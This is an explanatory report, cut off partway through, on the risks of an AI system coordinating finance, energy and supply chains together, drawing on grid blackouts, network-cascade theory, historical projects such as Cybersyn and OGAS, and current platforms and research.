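# AI that coordinates finance, energy and supply chains together: the risk of centralised decision authority and the proposed safeguards

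## How finance, energy and supply chains are kept stable, and how they depend on each other

Power grids, financial markets and supply chains all rely on automated stabilisation, which is software that detects disturbances and acts to bring the system back within safe limits. Most of this software works inside one sector. Grid controls respond to the state of the grid, an exchange halts trading when its own prices fall too far, and a retailer's ordering program tracks that retailer's stock. A cross-sector coordinator, probably built on artificial intelligence (AI), would monitor several sectors and choose or propose actions in all of them together. Partial versions exist, but nobody appears to have deployed one that covers all three sectors.

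The case for building an AI that coordinates finance, energy and supply chains rests on their interdependence, which means that one sector relies on another to operate, so failures and remedies in one can affect the other. The main worry is about decision authority, the ability to make a decision take effect, regardless of who has the formal right to make it. A system that could cut a factory's power, withhold its credit and redirect its deliveries would have a great deal of decision authority, and so would whoever ran it. The extreme case is a concentration of power, in which a few people, organisations or systems can act without effective checks from others.

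Authority over these sectors is currently divided. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how separate agencies in the United States each convene the owners and operators of one critical sector. It adds that no single actor has authority across all the regulators, infrastructure operators, AI laboratories and cloud providers that would have to respond to an AI accident.

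### What each sector keeps stable

On an electricity grid, generation has to match consumption from moment to moment, and the frequency of the alternating current shows whether it does. The target in North America is 60 hertz (Hz). Frequency drops when customers draw more power than the power stations supply. If it drops far enough, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes the shortage worse. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages*, a report on the Texas power crisis, clearly describes the grid's controls. It came from a joint inquiry by NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, and FERC, the federal energy regulator.

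Governors on the generators raise output within seconds of a drop in frequency. Each governor responds to a local measurement, without central instruction. Engineers call this primary response, and it works only if the running plants have spare capacity. A 500 MW unit already producing 475 MW can add only 25 MW. Secondary response comes from a central program, automatic generation control, which raises and lowers the output of selected plants until frequency returns to its target. Tertiary control is slower and is carried out by human operators, who redispatch the system by changing which plants run and at what level, or call on customers who have agreed to switch off.

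When these measures fall short, operators shed load, which means deliberately cutting customers off. A person gives the order if frequency is falling slowly, but relays open the circuits automatically if it is falling fast. On the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which serves 90 per cent of the state's demand, the first automatic cut comes at 59.3 Hz and disconnects 5 per cent of the load.

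Finance has no single measure of stability like the frequency of a power grid. The authorities try to keep pricing orderly and preserve liquidity, meaning the ability of sound institutions to pay what they owe on time. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent financial system*, compare finance to a brain that turns dispersed information into price signals, which the rest of the economy uses to allocate resources. If that is right, a malfunction in finance spreads to the rest of the economy.

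Trading halts are the quick, automatic tool for stabilising financial markets. For most of the trading day, US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous close, and again at 13 per cent; at 20 per cent they close until the next day. A halt gives traders time to check their positions and find funding, but it adds no money to the market. Any emergency money comes from the central bank, whose officials decide over hours or days whether to lend cash against collateral to institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere. US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, which Aldasoro and colleagues associate with cascades and herding among early rule-based trading programs.

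Supply chains move more slowly, and keeping them stable means keeping goods flowing to whoever needs them. Stock is the main buffer. A typical inventory program places an order when stock falls to the amount the firm expects to use while waiting for delivery, plus a reserve. A plant that uses 100 valves a day, waits ten days for delivery and keeps 300 spare would reorder when it has 1,300 left. When the reserve runs down, managers look for another supplier or route, which can take days or weeks. If there is still not enough, sellers or governments ration what remains by contract, quota or priority.

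Supply chains can take most of a year to recover from a disruption. During the February 2021 storm in Texas, the worst of the power grid's frequency emergency was over in about two hours. NERC cites analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas who estimated that the state's petrochemical and refining output that month was half its January level, and who expected the effects on supply chains to last until the end of the year. A coordinator for all three sectors would therefore have to handle disturbances that last seconds and others that last months, and it could hardly give people the same role in both.

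### Four levels of delegation

A system's authority depends on what a person still has to do before its decision takes effect. At the lowest level, the system advises. Much of the AI that *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (Nazari, Varmazyari and colleagues, 2025) surveys works this way, such as models that predict where a storm will cause outages so that a utility can decide where to send its repair crews. At the next level, the system prepares an action, such as a purchase order or a switching sequence, and waits for someone to approve it before acting.

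A system that acts unless stopped goes ahead after a delay, so anyone who objects has to intervene in time. Generator protection in Texas comes close to this arrangement. When frequency falls below 59.4 Hz, timers start on the relays at many power stations. If it stays there for nine minutes, the relays disconnect the stations. Operators can't cancel the disconnection directly, but they can prevent it by raising the frequency in time.

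At the top level the system acts alone, as governors, fast relays, trading halts and high-frequency trading programs do. Aldasoro and colleagues explain that high-frequency trading became autonomous early because feedback is quick and the data are plentiful and already digital. They think autonomous systems might in time gain an advantage in slower markets too, such as bond markets.

One emergency can involve several levels. In Texas, ERCOT's operators decide how many megawatts to cut, local utilities decide which circuits to open, and relays disconnect customers automatically if frequency falls too fast for either to respond.

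Some disturbances can only be handled automatically, but automatic action helps only against faults its designers anticipated. On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. According to S&P Global, three generation trips in southwest Spain removed 2,200 MW within seconds. Voltage rose, which triggered further disconnections, and then frequency fell. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19 and that the lines to France and Morocco disconnected two seconds later.

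Automatic load shedding activated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was too much voltage, and cutting customers off tends to push voltage up. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, an expert panel's report published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, lists several interacting factors rather than a single cause, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and uneven stabilising capabilities. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the whole cascade lasted about 90 seconds, and restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Nazari and colleagues note that the failure also disrupted transport and communications.

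Even a system that can act alone may face a local veto, the power of a sector's operator or regulator to refuse or limit a coordinator's instruction. Neighbouring grid operators already have a similar power over each other's requests. On the evening of 16 February 2021, MISO, which runs the grid in a long strip of the central United States, was sending power to its southern region up to an agreed limit of 3,000 MW. At 5:50 p.m. it asked the other operators for permission to send 3,700 MW. They refused twenty minutes later because several lines on neighbouring systems were already at risk of overload. At 6:40 p.m. MISO cut off 700 MW of demand in its southern region. The refusal protected the neighbours' lines, but customers in MISO's south lost power. An operator with authority over all of these grids could have imposed either the power cuts or the added risk to the lines.

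### A cascade between gas and electricity: Texas, February 2021

Texas generates much of its electricity from natural gas and uses electricity to produce and process the gas. Gas wells began to freeze around 7 February 2021, as an arctic front approached. Some companies shut wells down to protect them, and gathering and processing plants also failed. Many power stations had bought gas, or space on the pipelines, under contracts that did not guarantee delivery. FERC and NERC's inquiry slides, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), show gas production in Texas down 70.1 per cent between 8 and 17 February, compared with the January average.

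Demand on ERCOT's grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February. Two hours later power stations began to fail, and the grid lost about 6,000 MW more in three hours, over half of it to freezing. According to NERC's reconstruction, ERCOT declared an emergency at 12:15 a.m. and ordered its first cut in demand, of 1,000 MW, at 1:20. That briefly brought frequency back to 60 Hz. Then five more generators, totalling 1,712 MW, failed or ran down to zero in five minutes. ERCOT ordered another 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:45 and 3,000 MW at 1:50.

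At 1:51 a.m. frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, starting nine-minute timers on relays that would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation. Losing that generation could have blacked out the entire grid. Frequency reached a low of 59.304 Hz at 1:54. A further 3,500 MW cut in demand at 1:55 brought it back above 59.4 Hz, after 4 minutes and 23 seconds below that level. ERCOT had ordered 10,500 MW of demand cuts by 2 a.m. and 20,000 MW by 7 p.m.

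Some of those cuts fell on the gas industry. Utilities keep lists of critical customers, such as hospitals, whose circuits they leave on, but most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on these lists. Sites without power produced less gas, which further reduced electricity generation. ERCOT had not foreseen this because it orders the cuts but leaves the choice of circuits to others.

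Power cuts did disable some of the gas supply and so cause more power cuts, as is popularly believed, but the size of the effect is uncertain. FERC and NERC attribute 21.5 per cent of the fall in gas production to loss of power, 25.3 per cent to freezing and 18 per cent to precautionary shutdowns. The figure for loss of power combines lines that the weather brought down with deliberate cuts, and NERC concedes that nobody knows the split. Power outages already accounted for 18 per cent of the decline on 14 February, a day whose figures include only part of ERCOT's load shedding, so the deliberate cuts probably made an existing shortage somewhat worse. Frozen equipment at the power stations caused 44.2 per cent of the generating failures across the affected region, compared with 27.3 per cent for problems with gas supply.

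The manual cuts also reduced the load available for automatic shedding. ERCOT's rules reserve at least a quarter of the load for relays to disconnect if frequency plunges. With 20,000 MW to cut for so long, utilities had to open some of the reserved circuits by hand.

More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, and at least 210 died. Over 14 million were ordered to boil their water, because pipes had burst and power failures had lowered the pressure. The Dallas Fed's analysts estimated the cost to the Texas economy at between $80 billion and $130 billion.

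The remedies involved sharing information between the gas and electricity sectors, without putting both under a single controller. Texas passed a law that set up a committee to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas sites that feed it, and the inquiry recommended that utilities identify critical gas sites and spare them from cuts. In the grid to the north of Texas, two utilities had protected such sites during the storm by contacting the gas companies and either leaving the sites connected or making sure they had their own generators.

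### Points of failure and points of control

The Texas case also helps to distinguish two dangers that discussions of centralisation often treat as one. A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. If a gas processing plant has one incoming power line and no generator, that line is a single point of failure for the plant, even though nobody can use it to control anything.

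A single point of control is a position from which one party can direct, withhold or reshape what several sectors do. ERCOT's control room was one in a limited sense in February 2021, even though it was working properly. Its orders to cut power were lawful and probably saved the grid, but they also helped to shut down gas plants. The utilities chose which circuits to disconnect, so ERCOT could not have singled out a particular company or district by itself. A coordinator that also chose the circuits could do so.

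Redundancy protects against a single point of failure but not a single point of control. A spare line or a diesel generator removes the plant's single point of failure. But a backup control room that follows the same operator's orders, if anything, makes that operator harder to remove. An AI coordinator could therefore run on many servers in many places, with no component whose loss would stop it, and still be a single point of control.

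### Why dependent networks fail abruptly

Theoretical work on interdependence starts from *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in revised form in *Nature* in 2010. The paper examines how much random damage two networks can take when each needs the other. Its example is a power grid and the communications network that controls it, where each computer needs a power station and each power station needs a computer.

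It helps to begin with one network. Take a large number of nodes, join them at random so that each has *k* links on average, and then destroy some of them. Let *p* be the share that survives the initial damage. A surviving node counts as working only if it still connects to the one very large cluster that spans the network. Call the share of all the original nodes that work in this sense *P*. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the working cluster is e^(−*kP*), so

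*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*)).

This has a positive solution only when *p* is greater than 1/*k*. If nodes have four links on average, a working cluster remains as long as more than a quarter of the nodes survive, and it shrinks smoothly to nothing as *p* falls towards a quarter.

Now take two such networks and pair every node in one with a random node in the other, so that neither member of a pair can work without its partner. Damage in network A disables the partners in B. Their loss cuts other B nodes off from B's main cluster, which disables more of A, and the process goes back and forth until nothing further fails. A pair survives in the end only if it connects to the working cluster in both networks, and the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues for two equally dense networks reduce to the earlier formula with a square in it:

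*P* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kP*))².

The square in the equation makes the collapse abrupt. If *k* is 4, 62 per cent of the nodes survive the initial damage and only 1 per cent are in the working cluster, the right-hand side is about 0.1 per cent. A cluster that small therefore dies out, and only a large one can persist.

The threshold is *p* = 2.4554/*k*. (The abstract of the 2009 version has 2.445, apparently a slip, since the derivation and the simulations both use 2.4554, and solving the equation above gives the same value.)

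| Random networks, average of 4 links | One network | Two fully dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nodes that must survive the initial damage | 0.25 | 0.614 |
| Share still working at the threshold | 0, reached gradually | 0.314, then a sudden drop to 0 |

A single network can thus lose almost 75 per cent of its nodes before it fragments, but the dependent pair can lose less than 39 per cent. Just before the pair collapses, nearly a third of its nodes still work, which could falsely reassure an observer. In simulations with 128,000 nodes, cascades close to the threshold levelled off for many rounds. Some then stopped with a large cluster still working, while others that began with almost identical damage ended in complete fragmentation.

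Highly connected hubs make a single network robust because random damage rarely hits them. They offer much less protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

The model does not include electricity flows, so it cannot represent line overloads or voltage rises, and therefore most of what happened in Spain. It also leaves out distances and repairs. It assumes that small clusters stop working as soon as they separate from the main one, though in reality an isolated plant with its own fuel may carry on. It has no operators either, whereas in Texas operators cut off some customers on purpose to save the rest, and the grid did not collapse.

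The model's best-known illustration, the Italian blackout of 2003, is weaker evidence than it looks because the sequence of failures was simulated, not reconstructed from the event. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reproduces this sequence, which comes from running the model on a map of Italy's power and communications networks, with each server assigned to the nearest power station.

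The model's most consequential simplification is that every node depends completely on its partner. Havlin and colleagues review later work that relaxes this assumption, because some servers have emergency power and can run without the grid for a while. The pair of networks still collapses abruptly when 80 per cent of the nodes in each depend on the other, but it declines gradually, much as a single network does, when 10 per cent do. The engineering counterpart is fallback operation, which means that a sector can run safely without the coordinator, though perhaps less efficiently. These percentages come from idealised random networks and are not targets for a real grid or payment system. They suggest, however, that the share of each sector able to carry on by itself matters at least as much as the number of links between sectors.

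## The closest systems built so far

Project Cybersyn remains the best-known attempt to coordinate much of a national economy by computer. Chile's government built part of the system between 1971 and 1973 to manage the industries it had nationalised. The designers faced a problem similar to the one in the network models, which is how to connect many units while leaving each able to operate by itself.

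### Project Cybersyn

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in 1970 on a promise to bring in socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971, his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, but it had too few people who knew how to run them. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's history of the project, describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation CORFO, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for help. Beer worked in management cybernetics, which applied ideas about feedback in machines and animals to the running of firms. One of his main interests was how to keep a firm stable without taking away the autonomy of its parts.

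Chile's national computer centre owned four mainframes and could spare time on only one, so Beer's team designed a network around that machine. Factories would send it their figures by telex, a service for typed messages that ran over telephone lines, satellites and microwave links. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage that an earlier government had bought but never installed.

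The software, Cyberstride, looked for early signs of trouble in each day's production data. Government specialists had to study every enterprise, choose which indicators the program should follow and set an acceptable range for each. If a cement plant that normally made 900 to 1,000 tonnes a day reported 850, Cyberstride had to estimate whether this was a one-off, a lasting drop to a new level, or the start of a steady or accelerating decline. It used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new figures come in. Beer expected Cyberstride to replace the long monthly or yearly printed reports the government had relied on.

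Under Beer's design, a warning went first to the factory, where managers had a set time to solve the problem. The warning moved up to the committee for that industry only if the figures stayed out of range. If the committee also failed, the warning went higher, eventually to CORFO. Officials in Santiago were therefore meant to see a few unsolved problems rather than every plant's daily output. The reasoning is close to Friedrich Hayek's argument that much economic knowledge stays with the people on the spot, though Hayek drew very different political conclusions.

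Two more parts were meant to help officials make decisions. They would try out long-term policies on an economic simulator and meet in an operations room in Santiago, in front of screens showing the state of industry. Allende visited a prototype of the room at the end of 1972.

Cybersyn's one serious test came in October 1972, when thousands of truck owners went on strike. Medina describes the strike as an attempt to stop the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The government extended the telex network beyond industry and along the length of the country, about 5,150 km from Arica to Punta Arenas. CORFO set up a command centre with 20 telex machines, and Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open, track government trucks, and send fuel and raw materials where people needed them most.

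Medina concludes that the network helped the government to survive. The help came from the telex machines and the people who read the messages and gave the orders. She does not credit the forecasting software or the simulator.

After the strike, Flores still thought Cybersyn useful, but he had doubts because it could do nothing about runaway inflation, the lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices or hoarding. Several of these were financial problems. Beer, by contrast, drafted a report in December proposing to extend cybernetic management from production to distribution and consumption. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could try this. MIT's STS program, on its page for Medina's book, describes the system as "never completely implemented".

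Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) goes further and calls the project "a masterful branding effort". Beer did urge the government to use Cybersyn in its propaganda, but the project also kept supplies moving during a transport strike. This is good evidence that a shared communications network can help a government through an emergency. The software never had a proper trial, so Cybersyn provides almost no evidence about whether software can stabilise an economy.

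### Did Cybersyn protect local autonomy?

Allende wanted the system to decentralise. Medina (2014), in *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación*, recounts that when Allende met Beer on 12 November 1971, he insisted that the system include workers' participation and work against bureaucracy. Beer explained his five-level model of an organisation. When he reached the top level, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "finally, the people".

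The builders spoke in similar terms. According to 421, the Brazilian mathematician Carlos Senna, who worked on Cyberstride, told an interviewer that there "can't be a boss controlling all the variables". Beer said in a lecture in February 1973 that he was doing all he could towards "the devolution of power". He used "control" to mean a system's ability to regulate itself and survive change, which is quite different from the word's ordinary sense.

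When the project became public, the international press fed existing fears of an all-powerful state, and Beer's detractors accused him of building a top-down system that threatened individual freedom. This picture badly exaggerated what was running in 1972. Cyberstride could not issue orders, and it was designed to automate only the passing of warnings up the hierarchy.

Still, that movement mattered, and the factories did not control it. Outside specialists chose the indicators and the acceptable ranges, so they decided what counted as a problem. A manager could stop a warning from going higher only by fixing the fault in time. After the strike, Beer recommended that workers control the use of Cybersyn and design the models of their own factories, arguing that nobody knew a plant better. His recommendations suggest that the system did not yet work that way.

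The waiting period gave the factories some protection, but it was weak because it was a setting in a system that the government owned. A later government could have shortened it to nothing without buying new machines. The network was designed to carry production figures from factories to a computer in Santiago, but its use had already changed quickly during the strike, when a command centre used it to direct supplies across the country. Most people would probably accept that change in an emergency, but the command centre's superiors would have decided whether to return to the old arrangement.

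### OGAS and the Soviet ministries

The Soviet Union had considered a much larger system a decade earlier. In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a computer network for managing the entire planned economy, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS. The network would have had one centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, and would have covered both energy and supply chains. Glushkov also hoped to replace cash with electronic payments, which would have added part of finance, but he dropped the payments plan on the advice of the president of the Academy of Sciences.

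As designed, OGAS came closer than Cybersyn to coordinating all three sectors, but it never did so in practice. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames competition between Soviet institutions more than a shortage of technology. When the Politburo discussed the plan in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, partly because the rival Central Statistical Administration stood to control the network. The Politburo approved a reduced version. Ministries kept building separate computer systems for their own enterprises, and many of these systems could not exchange data.

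The ministries had good reason to care who ran the OGAS network, because each one's power depended on controlling its own enterprises and the figures they reported. Whoever ran the network could have checked those figures against everyone else's. The ministries in effect held a local veto, and they used it to prevent a single point of control. They did this to protect themselves, not the factories or the public, and as a result planners still could not see the whole economy.

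### Commercial platforms in finance and energy

Companies make today's widely used systems, and each customer normally buys a platform for its own operations. In finance, the leading example is Aladdin, owned by BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. BlackRock uses Aladdin itself and licenses it to other asset managers, insurers and pension funds. The *Financial Times* reported in 2020 that just a third of Aladdin's clients had holdings totalling $21.6 trillion.

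Aladdin takes in a client's holdings, trades and market prices, and estimates how the portfolio's value would change if, say, interest rates or oil prices rose. It also handles orders and can hold back a trade that breaks the client's own limits. The client's managers choose the investments and set the limits, so they can overrule it. Aladdin can include oil prices in its analysis, but it cannot open a pipeline or reroute a tanker.

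Palantir, an American software company, sells to energy companies and to manufacturers with complicated supply chains. Its Foundry platform combines data that an organisation keeps in separate systems. *Palantir gets £21m from Britain's grid, no competition* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, renewed its Foundry contract in September 2026 for £21.2 million, including tax. The contract runs until the end of July 2027 and covers two processes, Connections and Skip Rates. Connections concerns projects waiting to join the grid. A skip rate measures how often the control room passes over a cheaper power station or battery and uses a more expensive one.

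Decisions in both areas affect which companies get to build or get paid, so a lot of money depends on them. But NESO describes its system as an analytics environment, and analysing skipped plants after the event is very different from choosing which plant to run. NESO remains in charge of the grid, though it has said that it could not change supplier without significant cost and delivery risk, and that dependence carries its own dangers.

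Palantir's Chain Reaction programme is broader. Palantir announced it in December 2025 as an "operating system for American AI infrastructure", for use by power producers, electricity distributors, builders and data centres. Palantir says it aims to stabilise and expand the power grid and, with the chipmaker Nvidia, to manage the supply chains behind very large data centres, from power generation to construction. CenterPoint Energy, a utility with about 7 million customers in Texas, Indiana, Minnesota and Ohio, is deploying Chain Reaction to connect new demand faster and get a better view of its equipment.

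Chain Reaction spans energy and supply chains, but only for building and powering AI infrastructure. Palantir's announcement does not mention banks, payments or financial markets. TechInformed reports that the software reads material such as procurement emails and project documents, works out which companies depend on which, flags likely delays and suggests responses. That puts it at the advisory level. If a transformer is delayed, Chain Reaction might warn the builder and propose a new schedule, but the builder, the supplier and the utility would each still have to agree.

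### A plan for automated response across sectors

A United States government plan comes closer to automatic action in several sectors. In December 2025 NIST, the federal standards institute, announced $20 million for two AI centres, both operated by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. One is for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and its aims include detecting threats in real time, automating responses and predicting failures (MITRE, 2025).

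According to an August 2026 update from NIST, the centre is to develop AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks by themselves, for "ultra-high-speed cyberthreat detection and remediation". The agents are meant to protect infrastructure including power grids, telecommunications networks, water treatment plants, financial platforms and healthcare. NIST describes the work as a two-year sprint towards commercial use.

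Remediation in cybersecurity can mean blocking traffic, shutting off an account or isolating a computer. If the computer controls a substation or settles payments, isolating it also interrupts the service. A security agent could gain the authority to stop part of a power grid or a payment system, even though nobody thinks of it as running either. If the agent acts very quickly, a person could set the rules beforehand and reverse a mistake afterwards, but could hardly approve each step.

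It is unclear how much of this will happen. NIST mentions a "human in the loop" for robotics at the sister centre for manufacturing but not for the infrastructure agents, and it does not explain who would approve the agents' actions or be able to undo them. The centre could just as well produce separate tools for separate operators as a single system covering all the listed sectors. The agents would respond to attacks, not to fuel shortages or falling markets.

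When the centre opened, NIST gave Cybersecurity Dive no examples of specific projects. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told the same publication that AI is much less reliable than the components engineers normally accept in infrastructure. He said existing standards are written for fallible people working with equipment that does not fail, whereas AI does fail, and not always in the way people do. He did not think this ruled AI out, but he expected few systems to get beyond demonstrations until designers learn to allow for such failures. A critic quoted by CyberScoop said centres like this too often leave out the people who run the power grids and water systems.

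### An AI that connected sixteen economic models

The broadest system so far only performs analysis. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, and within days the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried roughly a fifth of the oil the world consumes, was closed to commercial shipping. Economists already had models of oil, shipping, gas and the wider economy, but different groups had written them in different programming languages, and connecting them by hand could have taken longer than the crisis. In *Agentic AI orchestration of heterogeneous economic models for rapid, multi-scenario analysis*, Golden, Indelicato and colleagues (2026) used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to connect 16 of these models.

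The LLM writes several scenarios from a description of the crisis, and an analyst reviews them. The LLM then turns each scenario into numbers that the models can use, such as the length of the closure and the amount of lost production, and an analyst checks those too. The program runs the models in order, so that estimates of war damage feed the commodity models and the resulting prices feed the models of the economy. When an earlier model has calculated a number that a later one needs, the program uses that number instead of the LLM's. Finally, the LLM writes a report for an analyst to review. The program has no autonomous mode, so it cannot continue past any of these three checks without an analyst.

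Looking at the sectors together revealed damage that the oil price alone did not reflect. In the Federal Reserve's oil model, the largest price rise, 60.5 per cent, came from a long closure without a wider war. A scenario in which war destroyed the Gulf's desalination plants, oil terminals and main gas complex raised the price by only 48.4 per cent, although it did more damage to the economy. Ranking the two scenarios by oil price would therefore have put the less damaging one first. In another scenario, with a short closure and a wider war, the water models showed the Gulf losing 30 per cent of its desalination capacity, affecting about 30 million people.

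The experiment also produced errors and disagreements that would have been dangerous in a system with authority to act. For the mildest scenario, one model put the loss to world GDP at 15.7 per cent, far more than any other model did. A later run, approved by an analyst, gave 0.157 per cent. The hundredfold difference looks like a confusion between fractions and percentages. A coordinator that rationed fuel or froze credit because of the first figure would have caused a crisis. One shipping model reported a 31.2 per cent loss of fleet capacity and another reported none. The program flagged these results and kept them in the record for people to investigate.

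Even agreement between models could be misleading. Four of them gave the same oil-price rise of 58.3 per cent in one scenario, but only because the program had passed the figure from one model to the next. Golden and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the match as independent confirmation.

All the reported results come from the models, so Golden and colleagues' claim that the LLM "generates no quantitative results" is true of them. But the LLM also proposes many of the inputs, which influence the results. In the scenario of destroyed infrastructure, no water model ran, so the program used the LLM's own estimate of the water shock instead. Analysts review such numbers, but Golden and colleagues accept that the LLM could still be systematically biased when it turns a story into figures, and they have not measured this.

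The figures are rough because most of the models ran in simplified form and the two most severe scenarios drew on only five models each. The models also cover finance only in part. They include inflation, interest rates and GDP, but the mild outlook for the United States assumes that no broader financial crisis breaks out. A coordinator meant to keep finance stable would have to model that possibility.

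### How the systems compare

| System | Sectors | What it does without human approval | Who can overrule it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersyn | Nationalised industry; supplies during the strike | Passes warnings upwards, by design | Government officials | Partly built, ended 1973 |
| OGAS | The whole planned economy | Never settled in practice | Party leaders and ministries | Blocked in its full form |
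| Aladdin | Finance | Calculates risk; holds back trades that break set limits | The client | In use |
| Foundry at NESO | Electricity | Analysis | NESO | In use |
| Chain Reaction | Energy and supply chains for AI infrastructure | Flags delays, suggests responses | Each company that uses it | Being deployed |
| NIST and MITRE agents | Power, telecoms, water, finance, health | Possibly detects and stops cyberattacks | Not stated | Planned |
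| Energy-crisis models | Energy, shipping, water, fertiliser, the wider economy | Runs models between checks | The analysts | Research |

Systems that cover many sectors have so far tended to lack the authority to act. The fastest-acting software, such as the kind that trips a grid relay or halts trading, responds to one or two measurements in one sector, while the software that covers most of the economy only produces reports. A cross-sector coordinator would need both breadth and authority. Companies could build one gradually, rather than as a single grand project like OGAS, by feeding a broad analytical system's conclusions into the programs that already place orders, make trades or schedule power stations. Each connection might look like a modest improvement to the firm that made it.

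Outsiders might not notice if such a system were in use. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* warns of "limited visibility" of where and how British infrastructure operators use AI, and of how much they depend on it. RAND Europe is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor this. The work uses detailed evidence from energy and water and further analysis of food and telecommunications, but does not include finance.

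## Why joint decisions favour a central decision-maker

The economic case for a cross-sector coordinator starts from the fact that losing a megawatt of electricity does more damage in some places than in others. In an example with invented figures, a grid is short of power and three groups of customers must cut their combined use by 300 MW: data centres that process payments, cold stores that keep food and medicine, and other industry. For a cut of *x* MW, the data centres lose 4*x*² euros, the cold stores 2*x*² and other industry *x*². Each further megawatt cut causes a larger loss than the one before because businesses switch off their least important equipment first.

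The simplest rule is to cut everyone by 100 MW, which causes losses of €40,000, €20,000 and €10,000, or €70,000 in total. This wastes money, although it looks fair. Giving one megawatt back to the data centres would save them €796, and taking it from other industry instead would cost only €201.

Swaps like this keep paying until one more megawatt would hurt all three groups equally. Call the three cuts *a*, *b* and *c*. The loss from making each cut slightly larger is its derivative, which is 8*a* for the data centres, 4*b* for the cold stores and 2*c* for other industry. The best plan therefore satisfies

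8*a* = 4*b* = 2*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 300.

So *b* is twice *a* and *c* is four times *a*, which gives 7*a* = 300. The data centres give up about 43 MW, the cold stores 86 MW and other industry 171 MW. The total loss is about €51,400, 27 per cent less than with equal cuts.

The three groups would struggle to reach this plan on their own. Each knows only its own losses, and each is better off if the others take more of the cut. Other industry would lose about €19,400 more than under the equal rule, so it would refuse unless someone compensated or compelled it. The other two groups would together save about €38,000 and could afford to compensate it, but they would have to agree on the figures while the grid was failing. A central decision-maker that knew all three groups' losses could work out the plan at once, and could enforce it if it had authority over them.

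The case for a central decision-maker is stronger when systems depend on each other. In the example, each group's loss depends only on its own cut, but in Texas, cutting off power to a gas plant also meant losing the electricity that its gas would have generated. Finding the best plan requires counting those knock-on losses, and an operator who neither sees them nor pays for them has little reason to count them.

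### What the planner would need to know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) wrote that economists had already worked out the conditions for the best use of resources. In brief, the rate at which one resource can replace another must be the same in all its uses. The equation 8*a* = 4*b* = 2*c* is a simple case of that condition. Hayek accepted this kind of arithmetic but thought it missed the point, because the data are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind".

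The missing knowledge is mostly about particular places at particular moments. Hayek's examples include a partly idle machine, surplus stock to draw on when supplies fail, and cargo space on a half-empty steamer. A cold store's manager might know that one chamber is nearly empty today, or that a shipment of vaccines arrives at four. Such details rarely reach a central authority, because officials compile statistics by lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and the differences they drop may be the ones that matter for the decision.

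Small gaps in a planner's knowledge can greatly increase the losses from an optimal plan. Suppose other industry now includes a glassworks whose furnace is at a delicate stage, so the group's loss today is 4*x*² instead of *x*², and the planner hasn't heard. The plan still takes 171 MW from other industry, and the total loss is about €139,600. Equal cuts would have cost €100,000, and a planner who knew about the furnace would have cut 75, 150 and 75 MW, for a loss of €90,000. The plan does worse than equal cuts because it concentrates the cut where the planner believes the damage is smallest.

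Hayek thought economic problems arise only because circumstances change, and an emergency changes them quickly. He proposed leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn from prices what is scarce elsewhere. In principle, this can produce the same plan without a planner, but it works less well when there is no time to trade. On the night of the Texas emergency, grid operators had minutes to reduce demand, and someone had to give an order using whatever information was available.

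### How AI could strengthen the centre

Hayek argued that decisions should be left to people on the spot because much of what they know is hard to pass on, and because no single mind could use it all even if they passed it on. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens both reasons, using a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés.

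The model belongs to the property rights theory of the firm. Contracts cannot cover everything that might happen, so it matters who owns the assets. Ownership determines what each party could still do if the others walked away. The parties first agree on who owns what. Each then decides how much to invest, for example in learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds, and a party that could do well alone can claim a larger share. The share each party expects affects how much it invests.

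The result depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ, measures how much more a little extra investment yields when headquarters directs both cafés together than when it directs one. If λ is 2, joint direction doubles that yield. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the ordinary yield that a manager could obtain without headquarters. It runs from 0, for a manager who can obtain nothing alone, to 1, for a manager who does not need headquarters.

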